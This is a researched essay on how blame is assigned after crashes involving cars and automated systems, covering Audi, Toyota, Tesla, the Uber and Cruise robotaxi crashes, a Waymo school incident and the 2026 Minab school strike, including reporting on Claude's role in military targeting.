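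*Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) takes the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame. The software probably did not cause the speed, but whether the car should have done more to prevent the crash remains an open question. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), a post on Marquette Law School's faculty blog, warns that the word "overridden" may mislead. In an older Tesla, pressing the accelerator with Autopilot on cancelled only the speed control, while the steering function and automatic emergency braking stayed on. If the newer system works the same way, investigators will want to know why it neither steered round the corner nor braked. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to count the Katy crash as a case of misattributed blame.

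A reasonable manufacturer would also expect some drivers to press the wrong pedal, because regulators and carmakers have studied that mistake since the 1980s.

### The Audi 5000

American sales of the Audi 5000, a large German saloon, more than doubled between 1978 and 1985, according to *Audi* (Wathen, 1987). As sales grew, so did complaints that the car accelerated by itself, often just after the driver had shifted out of park. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the accusation nationally and showed an Audi's accelerator pedal going down with nobody touching it. An expert witness for people suing the company had altered the car's transmission to produce the effect.

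Time put the alleged toll at more than 1,300 accidents, 5 deaths and 441 injuries. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. The broadcast can't explain the whole fall, because the dollar also lost much of its value against the German mark in those years, which made German cars more expensive. A WardsAuto columnist also recalls that Audis of the period broke down constantly and that buyers had heard rumours the company would leave the United States.

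In a 1989 report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, engineers concluded that in most of these accidents, drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

Drivers who reported that their Audi 5000s had run away said the brakes failed just as the engine surged. A car's brakes can hold it still against its own engine at full power. *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle* (The Truth About Cars, 2010) gives an eyewitness account of a racing driver showing this with a Cadillac. He pressed both pedals and burned the rubber off a rear tyre while the car stayed where it was. For an Audi to run away from a driver who was braking, the engine and the brakes would have had to fail at the same moment, and the brakes would then have had to recover without a trace. A foot on the wrong pedal explains both apparent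 failures, as well as the driver's sincere belief that the brakes had done nothing.

Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still argues that the report is wrong. But NHTSA continued to use the report's criteria to sort later complaints, according to a review by the National Academies. Audi wasn't the only company to receive such complaints. *Time* reported that NHTSA was looking into 573 reports about one group of General Motors cars and 110 about another. Those counts don't show which make had the higher rate of complaints, but a fault found only in Audis could not have produced them.

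Audi probably did contribute to some of these accidents, though not through the hidden runaway fault that most people had in mind. The 1989 investigators found that a faulty part in some Audis, the idle stabiliser, could make the engine surge briefly. The surge was too weak to cause a runaway, but it might have startled some drivers into stamping on the wrong pedal. The investigators also thought that the pedal layout, which differed from that of large American cars, might have made mistakes more likely. *Audi Sudden Acceleration*, by the Center for Auto Safety, the campaign group that led the accusations, adds that Audi's American distributor did not give the regulator all its acceleration complaints until January 1987.

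### Damage to other Audis

*Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products* (Sullivan, 1990) found that the 5000's troubles also reduced demand for other Audis. The paper developed a method for measuring how information about one product changes demand for others sold under the same name. It also found that the first major redesign of a Jaguar in seventeen years had increased demand for other Jaguars.

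This is spillover within one company rather than between companies, and some of it may have been sensible. In May 1987 the distributor agreed to recall 25,000 other cars, including the smaller Audi 4000, because they had the same five-cylinder engine as the 5000 and needed new idle stabilisers. Shoppers who avoided the 4000 were right to suspect that it shared parts and faults with the 5000, though any fear of a runaway engine was mistaken.

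Audi's reputation was slow to recover, even after good news about its cars. When the regulator crash-tested the 5000's successor in late 1989, the driver dummy suffered the lowest crash force ever recorded in that kind of test, according to *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece. The WardsAuto columnist remembers that most car buyers that year still believed the cars were to blame.

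### The shift interlock

Audi responded to the accusations with a device called a shift interlock. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Audi is looking to two new models to halt sales slide* (1988), the driver has to press the brake firmly before the gear lever will move out of park or neutral. This guards against the error that the regulator later identified, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake cannot put the car in gear and discovers the mistake before the car moves. The interlock would have done much less if an engine fault had been the cause.

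Audi fitted the shift lock to new models and recalled older cars to add it, while insisting that drivers were at fault. The Center for Auto Safety objected that some cars with the lock had already crashed. Such crashes were to be expected, because the lock does nothing for a driver who shifts correctly and then moves a foot to the wrong pedal. But it removed one common way for the accidents to begin, and the regulator predicted that it would reduce their number. American rules have required such locks on new automatic cars since 2010, mainly to stop children from putting parked cars in gear.

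The safety gain therefore followed from largely mistaken blame. The public accused Audi of building cars that accelerated on their own, and the company responded with a cheap precaution against driver error. A reasonable manufacturer might have owed its customers that precaution anyway once it knew that hundreds of them were making the same mistake. But Audi also had a strong commercial reason to find a real remedy, because denying the fault had not brought its customers back. Without that pressure, it might have kept blaming drivers and left the gear lever unchanged.

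### Toyota, where some of the accusations were true

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, crashed near San Diego after its accelerator jammed, and all four people in the car died. A dealer had fitted a floor mat meant for another model, and it had trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because their mats could trap the pedal, and millions more because their accelerator pedals stuck or were slow to spring back.

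Many people suspected a fault in the electronics that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for one. In February 2011, after ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The mats and the sticking pedals remained the only known defects behind the crashes, and drivers had probably caused many of the other crashes by pressing the wrong pedal.

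Failing to find a fault doesn't prove there is none, and experts for people suing Toyota still argued that its software was defective. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the plaintiffs' lawyers relied partly on Toyota's internal reports of problems with the electronic controls, and partly on its cars' lack of a brake override, which cuts the engine's power when the driver presses both pedals. Other manufacturers had already fitted one. Toyota settled the litigation for $1.5 billion.

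An override protects a driver whose accelerator is trapped under a mat but doesn't help one who presses the accelerator instead of the brake. The lack of an override therefore mattered most in the crashes that Toyota's defects had caused. After the NASA study, the U.S. Department of Transportation said that it was considering a rule to require overrides and event data recorders in all cars, and that it would study whether better pedal design could prevent mistakes.

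In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation by the US Department of Justice, and admitted it had misled customers about the mats and the pedals. People who blamed Toyota's electronics in 2010 were probably wrong about the cause, but they had good reason to distrust the company. If investigators had looked only at the electronics, a careless company would have escaped blame for defects that killed people.

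### How long official findings take

The table compares the delays. The delay for Toyota is measured from the crash near San Diego, although suspicion of the electronics grew over the following months.

| Accusation | First widely reported | Official finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Audi 5000 accelerates by itself | November 1986 | Early 1989 | Just over 2 years |
| Toyota's electronics cause runaway cars | August 2009 | February 2011 | About 17 months |
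| A Tesla in Spring had no driver | April 2021 | February 2023 | Almost 22 months |
| Tesla's software drove into a house in Katy | June 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) | 26 days |

Investigations take almost as long to reach final findings as they did in the 1980s, but useful evidence now appears sooner. The Audi investigators had to infer the cause from undamaged brakes and drivers' memories. In Katy, the car had recorded the pedal's position. Even in Spring, where the fire destroyed the main storage device, investigators recovered data on speed and accelerator movement from a damaged module.

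Audi lost a great deal during the delay, but not every company does. When the NTSB published its preliminary report on Katy, Tesla's shares were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Condon. Share prices reflect many things besides one crash, and investors may care more about Tesla's plans than its reputation with drivers, but the accusation had clearly not ruined the company by then.

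### When juries make manufacturers pay

Cases like these seldom end in a verdict against the manufacturer. Marchant and Bazzi report that American litigants resolved between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims over car accidents each year from 2000. They resolved fewer than 200 product liability claims a year against vehicle makers, and fewer than 50 a year when Marchant and Bazzi wrote in 2020. The two expect more product liability claims as software takes over the driving, since there will be no driver to sue.

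In December 2017, a motorcyclist in San Francisco ran into a General Motors car that was driving itself and had just abandoned a lane change. According to the police report, the motorcyclist was solely at fault, but the motorcyclist sued GM, which settled for an undisclosed sum. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a human had been driving, and suggest that GM may have feared bad publicity or a hostile jury. The settlement could also have been small enough to cost less than a trial.

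When juries make a manufacturer pay after a crash that someone else caused, it is often because the car made the injuries worse. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a maker must take reasonable care to protect people in a collision, because some collisions are certain to happen whoever causes them. Lawyers call this the crashworthiness doctrine. A maker can be a but-for cause of a burn without having caused the crash, so such a verdict isn't in itself misattributed blame.

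Juries can still judge the design unfairly. In *General Motors v. Moseley*, a Georgia case, a drunk driver hit a GM pickup truck, and the pickup's young driver died in the resulting fire. GM had mounted the fuel tanks on the truck's sides. It argued that rivals' rear-mounted tanks were more dangerous in rear collisions and that its own trucks were at least as safe overall. The jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. An appeals court later ordered a new trial.

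Marchant and Bazzi found that juries in these cases largely ignored the overall safety record and considered only the kind of crash being tried. Suppose that for every million trucks, side tanks lead to 10 deaths by fire in side collisions and 5 in rear collisions, while rear tanks lead to 4 and 14. Side tanks are safer overall, with 15 deaths against 18. But if the truck had a side tank, most families of people burned in side collisions could truthfully say that a rear tank would have prevented the death, and if it had a rear tank, most families of people burned in rear collisions could say the same of a side tank. A manufacturer could therefore lose in court whichever design it chose. This argument fails if a third design is safer than both, and GM's later trucks had the tank inside the frame.

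The same problem could be worse for software, because after a crash an expert witness can usually point to a few lines of code that would have avoided it, even though the developer had to choose beforehand among countless possible improvements.

Marchant and Bazzi also identify evidence that makes a verdict against the manufacturer more likely, including similar earlier accidents, internal reports showing that the company knew of the danger, and a safer design that was available when the company built the product. Compliance with government standards helps the defence, and Arizona bars punitive damages against manufacturers that comply. All of this is relevant to what a reasonable manufacturer would have known and done, so jurors aren't simply reacting to the injury.

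However, jurors may judge a company by its number of earlier accidents and ignore how many trips it made. In one experiment that Marchant and Bazzi cite, people eligible for jury service compared two chemical companies. Both had had two accidents, but one had made 10,000 trips and the other 50,000. Participants judged the companies equally reckless, although the first had five times the accident rate. Marchant and Bazzi think this could help makers of automated cars if accidents are few. It could also hurt a careful developer with a very large fleet, because that developer will have more accidents than a careless one with a few dozen cars.

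### A driver two-thirds responsible

In August 2025 a jury awarded substantial damages against Tesla for a crash that the jury blamed mostly on the driver. He was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend.

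The driver's foot had been on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from controlling the speed, and Tesla showed at trial that his distraction was a but-for cause of the crash. The jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In the experiments on shared control, people also tended to blame the human more than the machine when both had made a mistake. Tesla's third of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The driver paid a $1,000 fine and settled the victims' claim against him for an undisclosed sum.

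Tesla's conduct after the crash may have affected the size of the award. TribLive reports that the company repeatedly denied having certain evidence about the crash, until a forensic expert hired by the victims' side recovered it and showed that Tesla had it all along. This makes it harder for the public to judge the company's denials. Investigators largely confirmed the statements Tesla made within days of the crashes in Spring and Katy, but nobody outside the company could have known at the time that those statements were more reliable than the ones in the Florida case.

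The trial judge upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's supporters have since asked an appeals court to remove the punitive damages. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument confuses the company's share of responsibility for the crash with how badly it behaved, which is what punitive damages depend on. A company can behave recklessly and still bear the smaller share.

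A group of states makes the narrower objection that the court should have applied a Florida law limiting punitive damages to three times the compensation, Electrek reports. The limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, but $387 million if based on the full $129 million, which would allow the $200 million award to stand.

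## Two robotaxi crashes, Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The jury in the Key Largo case could divide the fault between Tesla and its customer, but criminal prosecutors have to choose whom to charge. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco seconds after a human driver hit her. The human driver fled. Within three months, Cruise had lost its California permit, its chief executive and almost a quarter of its staff.

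### What the Uber car detected

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, some way from the nearest crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 44 mph. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez as the car's safety driver, to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 360 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road where there was no crossing. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that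 she was walking into the car's path.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to keep the car from stopping for false alarms. The car sounded a warning and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before the impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez had been looking down towards a phone and braked only after the impact.

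The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system avoided the collision in 17.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people watch a machine that rarely fails. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the footage.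 The other contributing factors the NTSB named were Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The case against Uber looks strong by the ordinary standard of negligence. The company could foresee that a lone driver driving the same streets for hours would stop paying attention, and watching some of its own footage would have cost little.

The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 prosecutors there wrote that they saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but they didn't explain why in their letter. One likely reason is that criminal negligence in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care, a stricter standard than civil courts apply. It is also easier to show a jury a driver looking at a phone than to prove a crime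 from a series of decisions about staffing and software. The prosecutors decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety practices.

A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Police said a television talent show had been streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

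Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum, and no court ever ruled on whether the company had been careless. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

### The operator as crumple zone

Much of what happened to Vasquez fits Elish's idea of the operator as a moral crumple zone, where the person nearest to a failure takes the blame and the technology is protected. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' errors, even though the plant's operators had been reading misleading instruments and the pilots had to take over abruptly from an autopilot.

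A company creates a moral crumple zone by automating most of a task and leaving a person responsible for the rare failures. That person has little to do, so their attention drifts. When a failure comes, the operator is the last person who could have prevented it and the easiest to identify. Uber had cut staffing from two people per car to one, removing the colleague who might have told Vasquez to look up.

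An operator in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB, which had far more evidence than the public, listed her inattention first among the causes. The objection is to how the blame was divided, since only Vasquez faced a criminal charge for a death that Uber's decisions had made more likely.

### The first impact and the dragging

The Cruise car in San Francisco had no safety driver. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

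On the evening of 2 October 2023 a woman walked into a junction against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one. A Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, which was doing about 18 mph and hit her 0.78 seconds later. A car at that speed covers about 21 feet in 0.78 seconds, and few drivers could reach the brake in that time.

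Exponent concluded that this collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. In a blog post about the findings, Cruise dropped the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent also listed a contributing factor in the car's software, which had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided but had not anticipated that she might end up in the car's lane. The software sent the command to brake a quarter of a second before the car hit her, too late to slow it by more than half a mile per hour.

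Cruise bears much more responsibility for what followed. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, sticking out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped when its sensors detected that one rear wheel was not turning in step with the others.

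Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Whether Cruise was negligent depends on what it could have foreseen. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the reason for keeping a car still after it hits a person is obvious, and Cruise had written a software fix within about a month. The fix seems to have been easy to make, although hindsight makes the need for it seem more obvious than it was.

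### What Cruise told reporters

The first headlines blamed Cruise for the whole crash. San Francisco's fire department had announced that its crews found a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. The car had sent Cruise a 14-second video within minutes, so staff knew the stories were wrong. Shortly before midnight the head of government affairs, David Estrada, complained to a colleague, Prashanthi Raman, that not releasing the video felt like "fighting with both arms tied behind our back". Raman answered that the company was "under siege" and had "no fighting chance" against such headlines.

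Both had a fair grievance at that hour. As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, nobody in Cruise's leadership yet knew about the dragging, so the press statement the company issued at 12:53 am left it out.

At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel of 77 employees that the car had driven on after stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where this was discussed. At 6:45 senior leaders considered correcting the press statement but decided not to. One participant recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Another employee wrote afterwards that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

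Cruise's press staff kept showing reporters a video into that afternoon that ended before the robotaxi reached the woman. They also kept saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her, although they now had reason to know this was false. Several news outlets published the claim. On 5 October a reporter from *Forbes* asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman. The company chose not to answer, to avoid starting another round of coverage, and the magazine published the allegation the next day.

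### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise was only slightly more open with regulators than with reporters. Around 1 am, Vogt and Estrada favoured a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Two members of the government affairs team argued for the longest video available, and by morning the staff preparing the briefings had decided to play the full 45 seconds, including the dragging. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

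In his detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software engineer Dan Luu quotes from the preparation for the meeting with NHTSA. A company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an answer ready about why it had happened. During the meeting, Wood's home internet kept failing. He paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and none of his colleagues mentioned the dragging. Somebody later added "Not discussed" to the prepared answer. An hour after the meeting, officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also left their briefing without realising that the car had moved again.

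The video played properly at a fourth meeting that afternoon, with the city's transport, police and fire officials. The officials immediately noticed the car's second movement and asked to see it again.

Cruise's written reports had the same gap. Federal rules require a description of what happened before and after a crash, but the first two reports to NHTSA ended with the impact. A paralegal drafted both, two managers approved the first, and nobody reviewed the second. The dragging appeared only in the third report, in November, after GM had pressed for it.

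Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon after the crash and played it for the city officials, which would make little sense if it had planned to hide the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and a "myopic focus" on correcting the story that Cruise's car had started the crash. It criticized Cruise's dealings with the press more harshly, calling the impression the company had left with reporters untrue and inappropriate.

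Several facts weaken that finding about intent. Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, and its investigators did not interview any of the regulators. The investigators also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

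### What the crash cost Cruise

The losses built up over 14 months.

| Date | Loss |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| Late October 2023 | Cruise halts its driverless cars in every city |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the driving systems of 950 cars |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24 per cent of its staff |
| By January 2024 | Twelve people have left over the crash or since it, including the chief executive |
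| June 2024 | $112,500 fine from the Public Utilities Commission |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi service |

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, little compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise. Losing the permits mattered far more, because the company could no longer earn money or expand in its home city. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) lists discrepancies in what regulators were told as one reason for the closure. GM cited the time and money a robotaxi business would need and growing competition, so the crash may have hastened a closure that was coming anyway.

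### Punished for its silence, or silent for fear of blame

Cruise can be seen as punished for its own conduct, since its car dragged a woman and its staff kept quiet about the dragging. But Cruise may have hidden part of the truth because it expected the public to be quick to blame its robotaxi for a crash that a human driver had begun.

The late-night messages give the second view some support. Staff were answering a false accusation, and they planned their talks with officials around it before they knew of anything to hide. Quinn Emanuel writes that the effort to correct the press "framed" how Cruise spoke to the government. Even in late October, Cruise's chief legal officer thought that the people who briefed regulators had still been in the mindset of the night before, when their task was to show that Cruise's car had not hit the woman first.

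An unfair accusation explains why Cruise talked so much about the Nissan, but not so well why its leaders left out the dragging after 6:45 am. By then they were withholding evidence of their own car's failure, for which some blame would have been fair. Cruise's habit of playing a video and waiting for questions also began before the crash, so that night's headlines can't have caused it. Luu suggests a more ordinary explanation, that conduct the law firm found shocking in a company that can injure people would pass as normal, or even fairly open, at most large technology companies.

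Regulators punished Cruise over safety as well as its silence. The DMV's order suspended the permits both because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement and because its cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. When a colleague asked what had worried the DMV, the chief legal officer put the car's behaviour first and the disclosure second. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October and still opened an investigation two weeks later, which also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians. If Cruise had been candid, it would therefore still have faced an investigation and a recall, and possibly a suspension. But it would probably have avoided the charge of filing a false report, and its leaders would have had a better chance of keeping their jobs.

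Cruise feared unfair blame, and that fear seems to have made its judgment worse. But most of the punishment was for things Cruise had done. People clearly blamed the company without cause only for the first impact, and the damage from that lasted a few days.

### A Waymo outside a school

On 23 January 2026 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a nine-year-old girl during the morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, reports that she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road between two of them. The robotaxi braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

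Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, before its formal report was due. On 28 January it published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to the post, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6, whereas an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model. A spokeswoman told Semafor that the company had also given the details to a local journalist on the day of the crash.

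This was much better than Cruise's handling of the press, but it was still selective. The post mentions a "young pedestrian" who came out from behind a tall SUV, but leaves out the school, the drop-off and the speed limit, which readers need to judge Waymo's care. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, asked Waymo to release its video.

Waymo's comparison supposes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that such claims ignore what a careful driver does beforehand. He told Axios that a competent person would have adjusted to the chaos of the drop-off or taken another route. Some simple arithmetic supports him. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. The Waymo's braking took off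 at least

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 15 mph and braking equally hard would have stopped before it reached her. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, moments after the robotaxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

Some facts also favor Waymo. Its car was traveling well under the applicable speed limit. Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). It is also easier to recommend 15 mph in hindsight, when everyone knows where the child stepped out.

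The federal inquiries address this question. On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution so near a school at that time of day (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA has announced no result, and the NTSB was still investigating in September. Without waiting for the findings, labour leaders called for the service to stop (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, 2026), and members of the Los Angeles City Council proposed a motion about the crash, which the council's Transportation Committee (2026) took up in February.

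Waymo's service continued, and in July 2026 one of its cars was in a crash that began much as Cruise's had. A human driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and ran into the Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's report to NHTSA included the pedestrian's serious injury and the injuries the robotaxi's two passengers said they had suffered.

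Incidents in which nobody was hurt are better evidence that Waymo may have been careless around schoolchildren. After its cars drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, the company issued a software recall in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

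Waymo's openness and Cruise's silence do not fully explain why only Waymo survived. The girl in Santa Monica walked away, while the woman in San Francisco was seriously injured, and Waymo's car did nothing comparable to driving on with a person underneath. Waymo had also come through earlier inquiries. NHTSA closed one in 2025, after 22 reports of collisions and odd driving and two recalls by the company, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Early disclosure did keep the Santa Monica inquiry focused on how the car was driving, whereas Cruise's lawyers spent the autumn of 2023 trying to establish which video the DMV had seen.

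## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has released no record of the strike comparable to the car data that showed investigators, after each robotaxi crash, what the software had detected and when it braked. Critics soon said that AI had chosen the school, and many early reports attributed a decisive role to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Later reporting traced the mistake to a military database that people had failed to update, although the Pentagon reportedly also faulted its own reliance on AI in unpublished findings.

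The strike came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Saturday and a school day. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The Associated Press (2026) reports that teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were calling parents to pick up their children when the missiles hit.

Iranian officials gave death tolls of 168 and at least 175 in the first weeks. In April the local prosecutor lowered the count to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the toll at 157 to 168. It identified 123 of the dead as children, none older than 13.

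A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for the strike, and the missiles were Tomahawks, which no other country in the war is known to use, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump had first blamed Iran.

### What Maven and Claude do

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main program for planning strikes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the journalist Katrina Manson compares it to a Google Earth for war, with dots on a map that show what is at each place and whether it is friendly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can suggest and rank targets and propose a unit, a weapon and a line of attack for each, but officers have to approve every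 target. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

Palantir added Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role there differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger role, in which Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

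Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the claim that Claude suggested 1,000 may confuse targets suggested with targets hit. Even if Claude did suggest that many, the school may not have been one of them. Former military leaders told Albergotti that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while a fixed base like the one in Minab would have been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

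### How Claude came under suspicion

Claude was already in the news when the war began. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, recounts that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the attack. The Wall Street Journal then reported that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used it anyway, including to identify targets. Albergotti adds that the public had recently learned of Claude's use in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

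Within a few days, people read that the military was using Claude to help find targets, that Claude's maker objected to some military uses, and that a missile had hit a school, so it was natural to connect the three reports.

It is unclear who first said that AI had chosen the school, but a Massachusetts news site, This Week in Worcester, had published a version of the claim by 6 March. According to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, This Week in Worcester reported that an AI program had used archived intelligence to flag the school's position. One of its sources, a programmer who worked on logistics for the Defense Department, said that the department had built a Claude-based system into many of its core operational decisions over the previous year, according to Defense One (2026). A logistics programmer could know that without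 knowing how Central Command had picked a target in Minab. Defense One also objected that the description misrepresented Claude, which was only one part of Maven.

An expert had already offered a simpler explanation in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026) on 4 March. The expert had noticed in satellite images that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, and thought American planners might not have updated their lists.

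Anthropic itself helped keep Claude associated with the war. The administration had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its lawyers cited media reports that the Pentagon had attacked Iran with the help of the same tools it was now rejecting. The argument was sensible because it suggested that the Pentagon didn't really consider Claude dangerous, but it also repeated the link between Claude and the bombing. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had relied on AI in Iran.

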